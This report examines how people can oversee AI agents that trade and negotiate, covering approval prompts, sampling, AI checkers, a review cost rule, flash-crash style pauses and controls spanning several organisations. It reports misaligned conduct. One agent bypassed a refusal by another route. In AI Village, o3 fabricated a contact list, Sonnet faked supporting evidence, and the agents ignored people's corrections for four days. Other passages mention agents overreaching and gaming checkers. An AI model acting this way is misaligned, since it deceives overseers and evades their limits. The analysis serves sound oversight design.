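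A business can also discourage agents without openly refusing them. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, notes that a car dealer may control which prices it discloses, through which channels, and with what conditions. A dealer could answer every message from an agent but keep its best offer for people who walk in. The buyer would find out only by asking about the same car in person.

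## How people can oversee exchanges they do not read

Mandates, contracts and courts mostly help after an agent has made a mistake. To catch the mistake earlier, somebody has to check the agent's work, and companies that use many agents are running out of human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). By August, agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The researchers estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

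Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's figures by department, which assume that people read 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineers couldn't keep up with the reading even if they spent all 168 hours of the week on it, and checking a claim takes longer than reading it. A company in this position therefore can't promise that a person will read every exchange. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic, though, and managers don't read every email their staff write either.

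Interruptions are also a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting may do little harm unless an offer is about to expire. A bigger problem may be that agents don't signal which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

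### Four kinds of review

In CommBank's *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (2026), Sam Hemphill, an executive at the Australian bank, describes three kinds of human oversight: approving an action beforehand, supervising without intervening at each step, and spot-checking finished work. Hemphill adds that companies commonly have agents monitor other agents, but rarely rely on this alone.

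| Kind of review | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | A wrong date or price in the request | Problems that the request doesn't show |
| A person supervises and can stop the agents | Loops and slow failures | Very fast failures, and single errors that look normal |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | Errors that keep recurring | Rare errors |
| Another agent checks | Slips among thousands of exchanges | Mistakes that both models make |

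### Why people approve bad requests

Approval works well when the request shows everything the person needs to judge it. If the traveller's assistant pauses in A2A's "input required" state and shows her the new dates and the surcharge, she can easily spot the wrong week. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The traveller might approve the cancellation of her old booking without knowing that the new one has failed.

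Requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

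*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested standing rules that users wrote in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than simply asking users for approval, mainly because users who had written rules approved more of the bad requests they saw. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that overstepped their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. The 148 exclude requests that users blocked, so these figures don't show what share of all bad requests users approved.

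A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Refusals can also fail. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

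If agents sent fewer prompts, people could give each one more attention. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of prompts from its coding agent by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. It also suits coding better than dealing with outsiders, because a promise an agent makes to a hotel takes effect outside the sandbox. For such dealings, a budget or a list of permitted sellers, as in Nora's mandates, is a closer equivalent to a sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents' only alternative to asking the user is often an AI reviewer, which the user may have little or no control over.

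### Supervision and sampling

CommBank warns that an agent without proper limits could book 100 flights in two minutes. At that rate it would book ten in 12 seconds, probably before a person watching a screen could react. Supervision suits slower failures, such as the aimless conversation between Ash and Flux that researchers first reported as lasting for days.

Supervisors also need to be able to pause agents, withdraw their access and undo their work, because sending them a message may not be enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes four agents that were organising an event in a public experiment called AI Village. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other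 agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

Reading a random sample of exchanges works well for finding common errors. Suppose 1% of a hotel agent's exchanges contain an error, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors she reads. If she reads 100 exchanges, she has a 55% chance of finding at least one error, and if she reads 300, the chance rises to 91%. If only one exchange in 1,000 contains an error, her chance with 100 exchanges is about 8%. Samples can also reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as the price gap between strong and weak agents in Project Deal. The review comes too late to prevent errors for the customers in the sample, although the company may still be able to compensate them.

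Reviewers need checking too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who stop asking questions have probably stopped reviewing. Its proposed remedies include moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Unlike a record of approvals, this measures how well reviewers perform at their real workload.

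### Agents that check other agents

A checking agent can read every exchange without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

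A checker can repeat the agent's answer in 60% of the cases they both get wrong and still miss far fewer than 60% of the agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a checker that works out its own answers gets 40 of the same cases wrong. If it repeats the agent's answer in 60% of those 40, it approves 24 mistakes. It disagrees with the agent on the other 76, so a person can look at them.

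Using another developer's model may reduce the overlap, but the agents in AI Village came from several companies and still shared a false belief. Giving the checker separate evidence is probably more useful. For example, the checker could look up the booking through the hotel's API instead of judging whether the conversation sounds right.

Checkers vary widely in quality, as the screening of public Agent Cards showed. Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent trained to satisfy a checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

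### A rule for deciding what to review

A simple rule is to review an exchange when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance of a harmful error, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance that the review catches it in time, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

Suppose p is 1%, d is 0.8 and a review costs $2, which would pay for three minutes at $40 an hour.

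| Loss from an error | Average loss prevented | Cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.01 × $200 × 0.8 = $1.60 | $2 | Skip |
| $5,000 | 0.01 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $40 | $2 | Review |

Review breaks even when an error costs the company $250. If an error costs $5,000, review would save money even if the reviewer caught only one error in 20. If it costs $200, even a perfect reviewer would only break even, so the company needs a cheaper way to find such errors.

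An AI checker could select which exchanges a person reviews. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 exchanges each contain a $200 error. The checker costs one cent per exchange, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound exchanges. A person then reviews only the flagged exchanges and catches 80% of the errors among them.

| Measure | Person reviews everything | Person reviews flagged exchanges |
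|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a person reads | 10,000 | 575 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $1,250 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 64 |
| Loss prevented | $16,000 | $12,800 |

Having people review every exchange loses $4,000, while having them review only those the checker flags saves $11,550. But the checker passes 20 errors that no person sees, so the company should also have people review a sample of the exchanges it passed. The estimate would be too optimistic if people tended to miss the same errors as the checker.

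In practice, c should include losses from delay and from wrongly rejecting good deals. The value of d also falls when reviewers have too much to read. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers.

### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each exchange as a separate risk. Suppose again that an agent handles 10,000 exchanges, each with a 1% chance of a $200 error. If the errors are independent, about 100 exchanges go wrong and the company loses close to $20,000. But suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the agent has a fault that causes this error in every exchange. The average loss is still $20,000, but if the fault is present, the company loses $2 million, which could bankrupt it.

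Under the rule, a company would skip review in both cases, because the loss per exchange is only $200. But when any fault would affect every exchange, reviewing the first one could prevent losses in all the later ones. The review would then prevent an average loss of about 0.01 × $2 million × 0.8 = $16,000, instead of $1.60. A company should therefore review the first few exchanges after it changes a model or its instructions, even if little money is at stake in each one.

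Irreversible losses are a different problem. If a hotel can move a booking back, L may be no more than the cost of a phone call. But as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own, or take back data its agent has sent. If a traveller's medical details leak, savings on thousands of other exchanges don't help that traveller.

For rare disasters, the estimate of p is also unreliable. With a possible loss of $1 million, review is worthwhile under the rule if the chance of an error exceeds 2.5 in a million. Few companies have enough records to tell whether their risk is above that. It is safer to always require approval for a short list of irreversible actions, such as disclosing medical details or signing a large contract without a right to cancel. Sampling afterwards can't prevent these losses.

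### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Automatic limits can stop agents that act too fast for any reviewer. The US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, which temporarily wiped out about $1 trillion in share value, is a useful precedent, although the trading programs involved were much simpler than language models.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the US securities and futures regulators concluded in their official report that the crash began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

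That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then sold them to one another. According to the report's figures, given in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program reacted to the volume regardless of how many people wanted to buy. For example, if resales raised the volume from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, it would sell 2,700 in the next minute instead of 900.

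At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM, an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. The pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price recovered. The original program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause apparently worked by giving other traders time to place orders. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though one episode can't prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling.

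FIA, a futures trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal after the E-mini pause, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. A second crisis hit individual shares, which the pause didn't cover. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that 8,000 securities and funds lost as much as 15% within minutes, and that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation of the cause.

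In response, regulators required every US exchange to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

The pause worked without anyone having to understand the cause first. A company could stop an agent that makes more than five bookings in ten minutes, or a hotel could stop one that waives more than €500 in fees in a day. Somebody also has to plan for unfinished work. If a limit stops the traveller's assistant after it cancels her old room but before it books the new one, she has nowhere to stay. The assistant should therefore keep the old booking until the hotel confirms the new one.

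### One organisation or several

The exchange could pause everyone's trading because all the E-mini orders went through it. A2A connects agents directly, so there may be no equivalent place to stop them. Reid and colleagues accordingly base their advice on who governs the agents. These are some of the controls they suggest:

| Task | All agents under one organisation | Agents under several organisations |
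|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | One log of all actions and messages | Signed records from each organisation, which investigators can join together |
| Finding who is responsible | An ID for each agent, linked to a named person | A shared identity system that every participant can check |
| Stopping a failure | Shutting down a lead agent and all its subagents | A shared platform that slows or pauses everyone's agents |
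| Undoing a mistake | Returning to a saved state | Cancelling before the deal becomes final, or using a dispute process |
| Testing | Trying out the whole system in a sandbox | Joint tests that all participants agree to |

Within one organisation, most of this oversight is ordinary management. The company can give each subagent fewer permissions than its lead agent has, check those permissions again before every important action, and set a time limit so that forgotten subagents shut down. It can also reserve some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills they need to review the rest.

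When agents from different organisations deal with each other, nobody holds the whole record. Each company can log its own agents' work, but a fault may lie in how two agents interacted. Reid and colleagues therefore want participants to sign their parts of a shared log, so that nobody can secretly alter them later. A signature proves that an organisation stands by its account of an action, but it doesn't prove that the action took place.

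Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent is negotiating to buy server hardware for up to $20,000. During several days of talks, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above $10,000. Had both agents worked for the same company, the manager could have cancelled the order. Here the seller may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agreement would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have given the manager time to cancel.

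A complete log doesn't guarantee that the two sides understood each other. In another example, two agents share a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent interprets this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions and a confirmation of the terms from both agents. The confirmation would have to name the unit and spell out the month, or both agents could confirm the same ambiguous record.

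Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and don't measure how well each one works. Few of the companies they consulted had deliberately connected their agents into larger systems, so many of the proposals for systems that span several organisations still need testing with language-model agents. A company may need these controls sooner than it expects. If it builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, it is already dealing with an agent it doesn't control.

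The traveller's assistant and an unfamiliar hotel may share no log, platform or dispute process. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in such open settings to assume that any counterpart may be hostile. One of the two options they give is to restrict what the organisation's own agent can do. The traveller could do this by letting her assistant accept any room with free cancellation but requiring it to ask her before accepting a non-refundable rate.
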